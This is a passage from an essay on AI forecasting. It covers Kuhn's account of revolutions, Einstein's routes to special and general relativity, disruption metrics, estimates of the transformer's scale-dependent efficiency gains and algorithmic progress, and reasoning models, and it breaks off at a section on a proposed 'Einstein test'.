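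Erdil and Patel also agree on much about the present. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel accepts that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. They mainly disagree about how far the software loop can run. Erdil doubts that the evidence is strong enough to expect it to continue through many powers of ten, while Patel thinks automated research will compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

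Judging by their arguments, Erdil should move towards Patel's view if a company kept its compute and outside data roughly constant and each doubling of efficiency still came sooner than the last, several times in a row. Rapid progress while companies keep buying chips would not be enough, because both of them can explain it. Erdil has already said, in a 2025 conversation published by Epoch AI, that his 2023 predictions about mathematics were too pessimistic.

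Patel should move towards Erdil's view if, at the end of 2028, AI still excels at well-defined problems but people have to choose nearly all the research directions. That would count against his date for automated research. He should also move towards it if AI takes over the research but progress stays close to its earlier pace because experiments or chips have become the bottleneck. That would count against his belief that superintelligence follows soon after research is automated.

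To raise his probability of an explosion before 2029 from 20% to 50%, Erdil would need evidence four times as likely if the explosion is coming as if it isn't. His own predictions for 2027 won't provide it, even if they come true. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence that year, would predict both as well, so seeing them happen would do little to show which forecaster is right.

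## What makes a scientific or technical advance fundamental?

Forecasters who disagree about when the Singularity will happen often also disagree about whether present methods can take AI past human ability or a fundamental breakthrough is needed first. The usual example of a breakthrough is Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Some people cite it as an example of a wholly new idea, and others as a discovery that would otherwise have come decades later.

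### Kuhn's line between normal science and revolutions

The best-known attempt to separate fundamental advances from ordinary ones is *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In what Kuhn called normal science, the researchers in a field share a paradigm, a set of theories, methods and model solutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, the paradigm's function is to supply them with puzzles to solve. Some results don't fit the paradigm, and if enough of them accumulate, the field loses confidence in it and enters a crisis. A revolution follows if a rival approach wins over the community.

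"Paradigm" had too many meanings, so Kuhn later defined a revolution as a change in how a field classifies things. The Earth became a planet, for example, when Copernicus defined planets as bodies that circle the Sun, rather than as stars that wander across the sky, as Ptolemy's followers had. Wray (2007) takes two further conditions for a revolution from Kuhn's writings in *Kuhnian revolutions revisited*. Researchers must already be disappointed with their field's existing practices, and their shared standards must be unable to settle the dispute.

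Ernan McMullin objected that Kuhn's category of scientific revolutions lumps together very different events. The discovery of X-rays changed no fundamental theory, while the Copernican revolution changed a great deal over a century and a half. McMullin sees a continuum, with routine puzzle-solving at one end. Alexander Bird's counterexample is the discovery of DNA's structure, which did not arise from a crisis and overturned little, yet created major new fields. Larry Laudan denied that science has any revolutions in Kuhn's sense, arguing that theories, methods and goals never all change at once.

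A revolution is also hard to recognise before it is over. Kuhn used the word only for changes that succeeded, so nobody can apply it while the outcome is in doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* explains that the winners afterwards rewrite the history to make the new theory look like the natural next step. In 1978 Kuhn moved the start of the quantum revolution from Max Planck's work in 1900 to that of Einstein and Paul Ehrenfest about five years later. People living through a revolution have little chance of dating it correctly if specialists can still redate one more than seventy years later.

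Some frameworks determine which claims can be true or false at all. The philosopher Michael Friedman still maintains that replacing such a framework differs in kind from correcting a claim within it. In Newtonian physics, for example, the question of how much the Sun curves space had no meaning. Friedman's main examples are Einstein's two theories of relativity, which came about in very different ways.

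### How Einstein found general relativity

Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, abolished absolute simultaneity. Observers in relative motion can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time and all be right. Newton's theory of gravity requires absolute simultaneity, because in that theory the Sun's pull on the Earth changes at the same instant the Sun moves.

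In 1907, while writing a review article, Einstein tried to reconcile Newton's theory of gravity with special relativity. As Norton recounts in *Einstein for Everyone*, this seemed easy. Gravity could travel at the speed of light, so that the Sun's movement would affect the Earth about eight minutes later. Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski, two leading mathematicians, thought the only difficulty was choosing among several good solutions. But Einstein noticed that in these theories a body moving sideways falls slightly more slowly than one dropped from rest. The difference was far too small to measure, and others who knew about it ignored it, but Einstein took it seriously because it contradicted Galileo's observation that all bodies fall alike.

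Physicists had long known that a person in free fall feels no weight. This happens because the mass that resists acceleration exactly equals the mass on which gravity pulls, which is just a coincidence in Newton's theory. Einstein's conceptual leap was to treat this equality as a principle. Objects released inside a closed box accelerating through empty space all fall to the floor at the same rate, so Einstein held that the box contains a real gravitational field. This *equivalence principle* let him make predictions with very little mathematics. Light crossing the box seems to bend, so gravity must bend light. Clocks lower in the box run slower, so a clock on the Sun should run slow by about one part in two million.

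Until 1911 Einstein worked mainly on quantum problems. By the summer of 1912 he had found another clue about gravity by imagining a spinning disc covered with rulers. The rulers along the rim shrink in the direction of motion but those along the diameter don't, so the circumference measures more than π times the diameter. Acceleration thus leads to non-Euclidean geometry, and gravity should too if the two are equivalent. Einstein concluded that the metric, a set of ten numbers at each point that fixes distances in space and time, should replace the single number in Newton's theory.

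He did not know the mathematics this required. His former classmate Marcel Grossmann, by then a professor of mathematics in Zurich, found it in the library, in a 1901 survey by Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita of methods that went back to Bernhard Riemann. Late in 1912 the two came "within a hair's breadth" of the final theory, according to Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*. Einstein's notebook contains the correct equations for weak gravity, but he rejected them because they made space near the Sun slightly curved. He wrongly believed that space there had to be flat for the theory to agree with Newton's in ordinary conditions.

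So in 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published different equations in a paper now known as the *Entwurf* ("outline"). *Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity* describes the theory as a hybrid. The theory already had the metric and the right laws of motion, but its field equations, which determine how matter shapes the metric, held only in certain coordinate systems. Einstein then argued that equations valid in all coordinate systems were physically impossible.

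Einstein and his friend Michele Besso also worked out what his 1913 theory implied for Mercury. The long axis of Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets could not account for 43 arcseconds of this turning per century, or one full circle in three million years. A letter quoted in *The Origins of General Relativity*, from the Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, shows that Einstein had hoped to explain this since 1907. He and Besso first got 1,821 arcseconds because they had made the Sun ten times too heavy. The theory's correct result was 18. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, show that Einstein kept quiet about the shortfall and went on working on the theory. They consider this perfectly rational, since explaining less than half of an anomaly is disappointing but not a refutation. The theory also predicted only half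 the true bending of starlight. A German expedition to the Crimea for the eclipse of August 1914 could have refuted it on that point, but war broke out and the Russians interned the astronomer.

In the autumn of 1915 Einstein discovered that the theory didn't work for rotation and that his proof of its uniqueness was faulty. He submitted four papers to the Prussian Academy in four weeks. On 4 November he returned to equations he had dropped three years earlier, on 18 November he accounted for all 43 arcseconds, and on 25 November he gave the final equations, in modern notation

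R_μν − ½ g_μν R = κ T_μν

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, the right side describes the energy and momentum of matter, and κ sets the strength of gravity. The second term on the left was the last to be added. Without it, the equation would require ordinary matter to have the same density everywhere, so there could be no stars.

The fundamental advances were the equivalence principle and the idea that gravity is geometry. Einstein borrowed the geometry itself, and he spent almost three of the eight years on a wrong theory, though that work proved useful. In *Arch and scaffold*, Janssen and Renn (2015) compare the 1913 theory to the scaffold on which builders place the stones of an arch, because Einstein could keep most of its structure and change one central definition, that of the gravitational field. The speed of his Mercury calculation, which astonished the mathematician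 David Hilbert, also owed much to his earlier attempt with Besso. Einstein later claimed that mathematical naturalness had led him to the equations, but his papers from the time show physical and mathematical reasoning side by side. Historians can't fully separate the two, partly because the notebook consists of equations without explanations, so reconstructing his method takes "educated guesses" (*Was Einstein a Lone Genius?*, 2023).

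General relativity is a standard example of a scientific revolution, but it may not be one by Wray's conditions. Physicists did reclassify free fall from motion under a force to natural, unforced motion. But few of them had been disappointed with existing ideas about gravity, and Mercury's orbit counted as evidence by anybody's standards.

### Special relativity had other near-discoverers

In the case of special relativity, there was a crisis, and several people were working on it. Experiments had repeatedly failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. In 1895 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz explained many of these failures by giving moving bodies a "local time",

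t′ = t − vx/c²

where v is the speed through the ether, x is the position along the direction of motion and c is the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres a second, two clocks a light-second apart would differ by a ten-thousandth of a second. Lorentz also assumed that moving objects contract, and in 1904 he extended his theory to any speed below that of light. Poincaré then showed that Lorentz's transformations form a group, meaning among other things that two of them in succession are equivalent to a single one. Giacomini (2025), in *Lorentz, Poincaré, Einstein, and the Genesis of the Theory of Special Relativity*, concludes that the theory crystallised out of a broader change in physics and was not a sudden break.

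The dates support this. Poincaré wrote his main paper between 27 April and 5 June 1905, and Einstein his between 18 May and 30 June, according to the chronology quoted in *Convergences and Divergences* (2025). But Weinstein (2012), in *Poincaré's Dynamics of the Electron*, denies that Poincaré found the same theory as Einstein, because Poincaré kept the ether and did not discover the relativity of simultaneity. Lorentz held that true time belonged to the ether and treated local time as a device for calculation. Einstein dropped the ether, which made every observer's clocks equally valid.

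Weinstein is right that this was a new concept, but it initially made little difference to the predictions. Djajadikerta observes in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories explained the known data about equally well. Einstein's later proved more fruitful, for example by leading to E = mc². Someone who judged the two theories only by their accuracy in 1905 would have missed what was fundamental about Einstein's.

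### Five things people mean by "fundamental"

Two theories by the same person, both central to modern physics, thus differ in how easily somebody else could have found them. This is one of at least five properties that people run together when they call an advance fundamental:

- **New concepts.** People come to describe the subject in terms they did not have before.
- **Size of effect.** The advance greatly changes what people can do or how they live.
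- **Range of application.** It helps with many different kinds of problem.
- **Surprise.** Shortly beforehand, most experts would have bet against it.
- **A long wait otherwise.** Without its discoverers, nobody else would have found it soon.

The scores below are rough judgements. Deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers, is the basis of nearly all current AI.

| Criterion | General relativity | Steam engine | Transistor | Deep learning |
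|---|---|---|---|---|
| New concepts | High | Low | Medium | Low to medium |
| Size of effect so far | Low | High | High | Medium, rising fast |
| Range of application | Low in practice | Medium | High | High |
| Surprise to experts | High | Low | Medium | High |
| A long wait otherwise | High | Medium | Low | Low |

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 combined familiar parts. Denis Papin had described a piston driven by condensing steam in 1690, 22 years before anyone made a practical engine from the idea. Engines like Newcomen's had been pumping water out of mines for over a century when Sadi Carnot published the first good theory of heat engines in 1824. The transistor, built at Bell Labs in 1947, drew on the quantum theory of solids, but the team had been looking for a solid replacement for the vacuum tube, so their success was not a great surprise. Two physicists in Paris, Herbert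 Mataré and Heinrich Welker, had their own version within months.

Several people independently worked out backpropagation, the main method for training deep networks, which calculates how each connection should change to reduce the network's errors. In 2012, a deep network shocked researchers by getting only 15% of the images wrong in a major recognition contest, while the runner-up got 26% wrong. But a group in Switzerland had won smaller contests with similar networks the year before, so a similar result would have come soon anyway.

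General relativity's score on the last criterion depends on when we imagine Einstein stopping work on it. The physicist Wolfgang Pauli said that Einstein had worked out general relativity alone, unlike special relativity. But by the summer of 1915 Einstein had lectured on his 1913 theory in Göttingen, and Hilbert soon began to look for better equations. If Einstein had stopped then, Hilbert would probably have found them within a few years, although the theory in the page proofs of Hilbert's November paper was still closer in important ways to the 1913 version than to the final one.

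In 1907, by contrast, nobody else thought such a theory was necessary. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström later offered a simpler one that stayed within special relativity. It predicted no bending of starlight, and it turned Mercury's orbit by about 7 arcseconds a century in the wrong direction. But Nugaev (2017) points out in *The Genesis of General Relativity* that in 1913 nobody had measured the bending, and Einstein's theory couldn't explain Mercury's orbit either. Without Einstein, physicists might have accepted Nordström's theory until an eclipse ruled it out. They could then have reached general relativity by another route, since, according to Pitts (2016) in *Einstein's Physical Strategy, Energy Conservation, Symmetries, and Stability*, particle physicists later used arguments like Einstein's, from energy conservation and the analogy with electromagnetism. A reasonable guess is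 that general relativity would have arrived a few decades later.

General relativity ranks first or joint first on three criteria and last on the other two, so a total score would be meaningless. The result also depends on how broadly the advance is defined. The 2012 network alone contained few new ideas, while "deep learning" covers half a century of work. Two people can agree on all the facts about deep learning and still disagree about whether it is fundamental, because one thinks it must produce a theory of intelligence and the other thinks it is enough that it works in so many fields.

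For forecasts, what matters most is how surprising an advance would be and how long it would likely take to arrive. If several groups are close to a discovery, it will probably come soon, whoever makes it. Nobody could have predicted when general relativity would arrive, because it depended on Einstein's thinking about how bodies fall.

### Measuring disruption

Some researchers have tried to replace such judgements with a number. Plain citation counts are little help, because scientists cite useful refinements as heavily as new departures. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, used an index that asks whether later authors still cite a paper's predecessors. It covers everything published within five years that cites the paper or anything in its reference list. If F later works cite only the paper, B cite both the paper and at least one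 of its references, and R cite only the references, the index is

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1, if every later work that cites the paper also cites its predecessors, to 1, if later works cite the paper and never its predecessors. With 60 works in F, 20 in B and 20 in R, it is 0.4. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which made quantum calculations of materials practical and helped Kohn win a Nobel prize, scores −0.22. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and many commentators concluded that science was running out of breakthroughs.

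Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attributed the decline to data errors. If a database has lost a paper's reference list, B and R are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such entries are more common among older papers, so the average falls as record-keeping improves. Park and colleagues replied that a decline remains after they allow for these entries. The size of the real trend is still in dispute.

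Even accurate records can produce misleading scores. Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity has no reference list, so it would automatically score 1, however much Lorentz had done beforehand. DNA's high score also seems at odds with Bird's point that the discovery overturned no paradigm. The index measures whether authors stop citing earlier work, which is related to new concepts but is a poor guide to how surprising an advance was or how long the world would otherwise have waited for it.

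Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen (2018) asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries was more important, rather than counting citations. This method can miss important discoveries such as relativity, because Einstein received his Nobel prize mainly for explaining the photoelectric effect.

### Does engineering have to wait for theory?

The comparison with Einstein also assumes that AI advances in the way physics does. Physicists want a true theory and would be dissatisfied with a formula that predicted every measurement but explained none, whereas engineers want a system that works. Newcomen built his steam engine without a theory of heat, and an AI method could likewise transform the economy without a new theory of intelligence. The lack of an Einstein in AI is therefore weak evidence that progress will stall.

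Some technologies do depend on earlier theory, however. Djajadikerta gives the example of radio. James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism implied waves that nobody had detected, and engineers later used those waves for radio. A system trained on the electromagnetic measurements of the time might have predicted every measurement perfectly and never discovered radio. Similarly, no series of improvements to coal furnaces would have led to a nuclear reactor.

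Satellite navigation fits this list less well, though people often include it. Because of relativity, clocks on the satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground, enough to cause position errors of kilometres. *Relativity in the Global Positioning System* (Ashby, 2003) describes how engineers launched an early test satellite in 1977 with the relativistic correction switched off and measured the drift for about twenty days. The drift matched the prediction to within 1%. Without Einstein's theory, the engineers would have been puzzled, but they could still have measured the drift and subtracted it. Theory is indispensable when it leads people to try something they otherwise would not, and much less so when they can see the error and adjust.

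Yudkowsky's essays on Einstein make an unusually strong case for insight. *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) defends Einstein's remark that he would have felt sorry for God if the 1919 eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity, because the theory was correct. Picking out one theory from 100 million takes about 27 bits of evidence, equivalent to the answers to 27 well-chosen yes-or-no questions. Yudkowsky argues that anyone with good reason to consider that specific theory must already have most of the evidence needed to believe it. *Einstein's Speed* (2008) adds that Einstein needed few new observations because he reasoned about the principles that any law of physics must obey. If Yudkowsky is right, better thinking can replace many experiments, and a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back AI researchers less than it seems.

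The arithmetic is sound, but Einstein's record gives little support for such confidence. In March 1914 he wrote to Besso that he no longer doubted his theory, whether or not that year's eclipse observations succeeded. He meant his 1913 theory, whose equations were wrong, even though he had reasoned from much the same principles as in his final theory. Those principles summed up centuries of observation, so he had plenty of evidence. His insight greatly reduced the number of theories worth considering, but it took further calculation to show that he had chosen the wrong one.

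AI developers can test many small changes to a model in a week, whereas Einstein had to wait years for an eclipse to test his theory. They can therefore get further by trial and error than he could, as long as what works in a small model also works in a large one.

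## Was the transformer a fundamental breakthrough?

The transformer, a neural network design from 2017, underlies nearly all of today's leading language models. Researchers still disagree about whether it was a breakthrough, although they have measured it more closely than almost any other advance in AI. It is several times as efficient as the design it replaced, the LSTM (long short-term memory), in small models, and may be thousands of times as efficient in large ones. This makes it a good test of whether results from small models carry over to large ones.

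### What changed in 2017

An LSTM processes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each token, it updates a list of numbers that serves as its memory, and learned "gates" control how much of the old memory it keeps. A computer therefore can't start on the tenth token until it has finished the ninth, which wastes most of the capacity of a chip built to do thousands of calculations at once. Information about the first token can also affect the last only if it survives every update in between.

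Vaswani and his co-workers at Google removed this chain, as Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, explain. In a transformer, each position in the text produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The network compares one position's query with the keys of the other positions, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values. In "Anna closed the shop because she was ill", the query from "she" might match the key from "Anna" best, so information about Anna flows to that position. For all positions at once, the calculation is

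Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and the softmax function produces the weights. Any two words are now a single step apart, and during training the computer can work on every position at the same time. The drawback is that the number of comparisons rises with the square of the text's length. With lists of 512 numbers, an attention layer needs about a tenth of the work of a recurrent layer (the LSTM's kind) for a 50-word sentence, but ten times as much for a 5,000-word text.

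Most of the transformer's parts already existed. Translation systems had combined attention with recurrent networks since 2014, and other researchers had used self-attention, which is attention applied within a single text, for summaries and reading comprehension. ByteNet and ConvS2S already processed all positions in parallel by another method. Vaswani and colleagues added multi-head attention, which runs several smaller attention calculations side by side, and the division by √d, which keeps training stable when the lists of numbers being compared are long. Their boldest step was to remove the recurrent network, and they found that attention worked better without it.

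In "Attention Is All You Need", the transformer's advantage over earlier models depended on its size and the language pair. On English-to-German translation, the smaller of the paper's two transformers beat the best earlier single model with a sixth of the training compute, and the best earlier combination of several models with about a twentieth. On English-to-French, the same transformer scored lower than every rival listed in the paper. The larger one beat them all, using a fifth of the training compute of the best single rival and a fiftieth of that of the best combination.

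### In search of a factor of 22,000

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to measure all progress in training methods at once. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation in which a model's loss depends on its size, its training data and its year of publication. Each passing year multiplies a model's "effective" size by a constant:

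N_eff = N exp(a(Y − Y₀))

Here N is the actual number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), Y is the year and Y₀ is a reference year. A similar formula applies to the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

This equation gives every model of a given year the same efficiency gain, whatever its size. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which better methods change how steeply loss falls as models grow. These fitted the data almost as well, so they could not tell from their data whether the gains depended on scale.

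Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, convert the eight-month halving time into a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and look for the inventions responsible. They started with a modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. Moving the normalisation step, which keeps numbers inside the network within a reasonable range, back to its older position raised the compute needed by 87%. Using an older optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, raised it by 67%. Most of the other replacements had much smaller effects.

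Such gains don't simply multiply. Four changes made since 2017 should together have improved efficiency 3.55 times, but replacing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in a Model T. Going from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency 7.9 times at this small scale. Estimates from other papers for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, bring the total to about 76 times, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

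Scale accounts for most of the missing factor. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. Loss fell fairly smoothly for both as compute grew, but more steeply for the transformer. The transformer is thus a *scale-dependent innovation*, an improvement whose advantage grows with compute. The curves for a modern transformer and one with the four older components had nearly the same slope.

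They then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations, their figure for a leading model's training compute in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total (logarithmic) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% | Small experiments, extrapolated |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% | Calculation from a published formula |
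| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% | Mostly estimates from other papers |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% | |

The shares are logarithmic because the gains multiply. The second row refers to a correction in 2022, when DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data. This gain also grows with scale, so scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The calculation assumes that developers had followed the earlier advice, but for many models nobody knows whether they did.

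### How solid is the total?

The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, gave a total of 6,930 times. The latest version cuts this by about half, to 3,360, so the 22,000 is now 6.5 times as large. The share due to scale-dependent changes has barely changed. It was close to 90% in the conference abstract, and MIT FutureTech, the group that did the research, had earlier estimated it at 91% for 2025 levels of compute.

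The total is so unstable because it comes from a very long extrapolation. The largest experiments used no more than about 10¹⁸ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the 2023 budget. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still matched the experiments at 10¹⁶ operations, the total would be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Ho, lead author on the paper that produced the 22,000 estimate, largely accepts the argument about scale in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), but calls the extrapolation heroic. He also accepts that his method may have greatly overstated the yearly rate of progress, because it assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time.

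The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the LSTM. During training, its error signals reached back over only 32 tokens, while the transformer worked with 128. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs. On the other hand, counting operations leaves out the transformer's most practical advantage. Because a transformer can process words in parallel during training, a chip can do the same number of operations much faster, which makes training cheaper.

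Earlier evidence on the slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite studies that found little difference in slope between network designs, and one on speech recognition that found a steeper slope for transformers. I trust the finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale much more than I trust the figure of 352.

### One pair of curves, many answers

Suppose that an old method's avoidable loss, meaning the part above the minimum that any model could reach, is aC^(−α) when it trains with compute C. A new method's avoidable loss is bC^(−β), with β larger than α. To match the new method, the old one needs a larger budget C′, for which

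aC′^(−α) = bC^(−β)

Solving for C′/C gives the new method's advantage:

C′/C = (a/b)^(1/α) × C^(β/α − 1)

The advantage is the same at every scale only if the exponents are equal, because C then drops out. Gundlach and colleagues found a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for the modern transformer. With these values, the exponent of C is about 0.39, so ten times as much compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times as large.

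Besides asking how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer, we can ask how much less a transformer would need to match an LSTM.

| Compute C, in operations | Extra compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer trained with C | Compute a transformer saves when matching an LSTM trained with C |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 15× | 7× |
| 10¹⁸ | 91× | 26× |
| 10²⁰ | 540× | 94× |
| 10²² | 3,200× | 340× |

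Only the top row lies within the range of the experiments. The bottom row differs from the earlier 352 because these curves describe a modern transformer with a good balance between size and data, while 352 is for an early one with a poor balance. Even with the same two curves and the same compute, the answer is either 3,200 or 340, depending on which model must catch up with the other.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer with more compute each year. The model's efficiency rises by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Measured efficiency can therefore rise steadily for years without anyone inventing anything new.

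Comparing the transformer with a better LSTM would change the result again. *xLSTM* (2024) describes an LSTM with a new memory structure that performs about as well as transformers at billions of parameters. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that such models reach a lower training loss than transformers for the same compute, so the transformer has no advantage over this baseline, at least on that measure. The size of the breakthrough therefore depends on the scale, the baseline and which of the two models has to match the other.

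### One leap or several steps?

In 2021 Yudkowsky argued about the transformer with AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects smooth progress in any field where many people are already trying hard, and he thought that within a few years it would be very surprising for a single clever idea to help as much as quadrupling the compute. He interpreted the 2017 translation results as a gain of about 100 times for German and 10 times for French. He was surprised and accepted that this counted against his view, but thought such gains would shrink as the field grew. Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size, and thought that earlier methods would probably have failed or levelled off if scaled up to the size of the first GPT models.

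The later experiments partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. The transformer's advantage exceeds Christiano's factor of four in nearly every comparison, but most of the 352-fold gain arrived gradually as companies spent more on compute, rather than all at once in 2017. Yudkowsky predicted that LSTMs would level off, but the small models' loss kept falling. In practice, though, a method that needs hundreds of times more compute might as well have stopped working, because nobody would pay for it.

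Joel Hestness and colleagues published smooth scaling curves for LSTMs in 2017, so people who call the transformer a single leap are wrong when they add that language models had no predictable scaling before it. Those who see several steps point to the three years between attention and the transformer, the earlier work on self-attention, and the number of separate ideas in the 2017 design. Christiano summarizes the history as researchers taking the LSTM out of an LSTM with attention.

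They are right about the design, but a design can change gradually while performance changes abruptly, or the reverse. The first cars were very different from horses but only slightly better as transport, so the average speed of travel rose smoothly. The transformer was almost the opposite. Its design was similar to those of the systems it replaced, but it then outperformed them by a widening margin.

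It is harder to know how long the world would have waited for the transformer. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives a good reason to expect a short wait. As compute grows, so does the advantage of a scale-dependent method, so people would notice even a clumsy version. A badly built transformer in 2026 might be only 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, instead of 1,000 times. Another view is that without the transformer, language models would have stayed below about 100 million parameters and the field would have stagnated. That view assumes researchers would have stopped looking for alternatives, and nobody can observe what would have happened. By the criteria used for general relativity, the transformer scores high on effect and range of application, but low on new concepts and on how long the world would have waited for it.

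### Where progress has come from since

If the transformer's growing advantage explains so much, later inventions must explain less than people assumed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), divides progress in language models into five categories.

| Source of progress | Examples | Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Network design, optimiser | The transformer, then probably less than 10× since 2018 |
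| Longer texts | Ways to save memory when the input is long | Very important, but he gives no figure |
| Engineering for particular hardware | Faster attention code, less precise numbers | Perhaps 20× over a crude first version, then a ceiling |
| Data | Examples by human experts, AI-written text, better filtering | Large |
| Changes that are hard to express as efficiency | Human feedback, reasoning, images | None |

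A tenfold gain since 2018 is only about 30% a year, far below the threefold yearly gain that follows from Ho and colleagues' work. Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a program that in early 2026 trained a model as good as 2019's GPT-2 for $73. Training GPT-2 originally cost about $43,000, or 600 times as much. He suggests that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, learning methods 5, engineering 2.5 and data 8, which multiply to 600. Since he chose these factors to fit the total, the calculation shows only that his account is possible.

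*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides a better test. Patel and Han combined a published model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with a public set of training text from each year, and scored the resulting models on fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold, close to Byrnes's guess of 8 and 5. But small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so the advantage of good data may shrink in larger ones. Patel and Han also think research on models was valuable mainly because it made huge training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. An efficiency comparison between small models can't measure that benefit.

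The most serious objection in the comments on Byrnes's essay is that the experiments covered only a handful of inventions. One commenter listed 15 untested techniques from recent Chinese models, and Gundlach replied that many of these came after the period the study covers. Small experiments could also miss the inventions that matter most at large scale, and mixture of experts may be one. Gundlach and colleagues give it a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites one estimate of 7 times at 10²² operations and another of 20 times at 10²⁰, with the advantage growing as compute rises. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the total from 3,360 to almost 12,000, within a factor of two of the 22,000. The transformer would then be one of several scale-dependent inventions rather than a lone exception. However, some of the best recipes for mixture of experts are recent, so developers could not have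 had the whole gain by 2023.

### Are reasoning models the next case?

Another commenter argued that Byrnes should have counted reinforcement learning as a gain in efficiency, since it lets a smaller model match a larger one. Developers now use it to train reasoning models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes many attempts, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely.

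The main ingredients of reasoning models, like those of the transformer, are older than the breakthrough. Researchers had used reinforcement learning for decades, and users of earlier language models had already found that asking for step-by-step answers improved the results. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. That is a large gain for one change, though these models cost more to run because they write so much before answering.

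The gain probably depends on scale, because training can only reward a model for solving a problem if it sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, that chance is below 0.1%, and there is almost nothing to reward. The same training could therefore be useless for a small model but greatly improve a large one. A researcher who had tried it on GPT-2 in 2019 might reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

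Choosing a baseline is even more awkward here. If models without this training level off below a certain mathematics score, no amount of compute would get them there, and the efficiency gain at that score would be undefined. The gain might be modest on easier tests. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025, with reinforcement learning and other later stages of training included. Some of that drop may come from small models that learn from the output of larger ones, since such estimates usually leave out the compute used to train the larger models.

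Reasoning models may be a bigger advance than the transformer, but the evidence is much weaker. Forethought thinks the gains from reasoning training probably grow strongly with scale, but knows of no study that has measured how they change with compute. Such a study would be difficult because the gains also depend on the data and all the earlier stages of training. It would also be difficult because there is no agreed measure of the ability people care about most, solving unfamiliar kinds of problems.

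## Could an AI make a discovery like general relativity?

When a model is trained on nearly everything people have written, its training data may already include the answer to any question its testers can grade. That makes it hard to tell whether the model can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. One way to avoid this is an Einstein test, which withholds the answer from the training data. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI only on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it would find general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

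### What a 1911 cutoff leaves to discover

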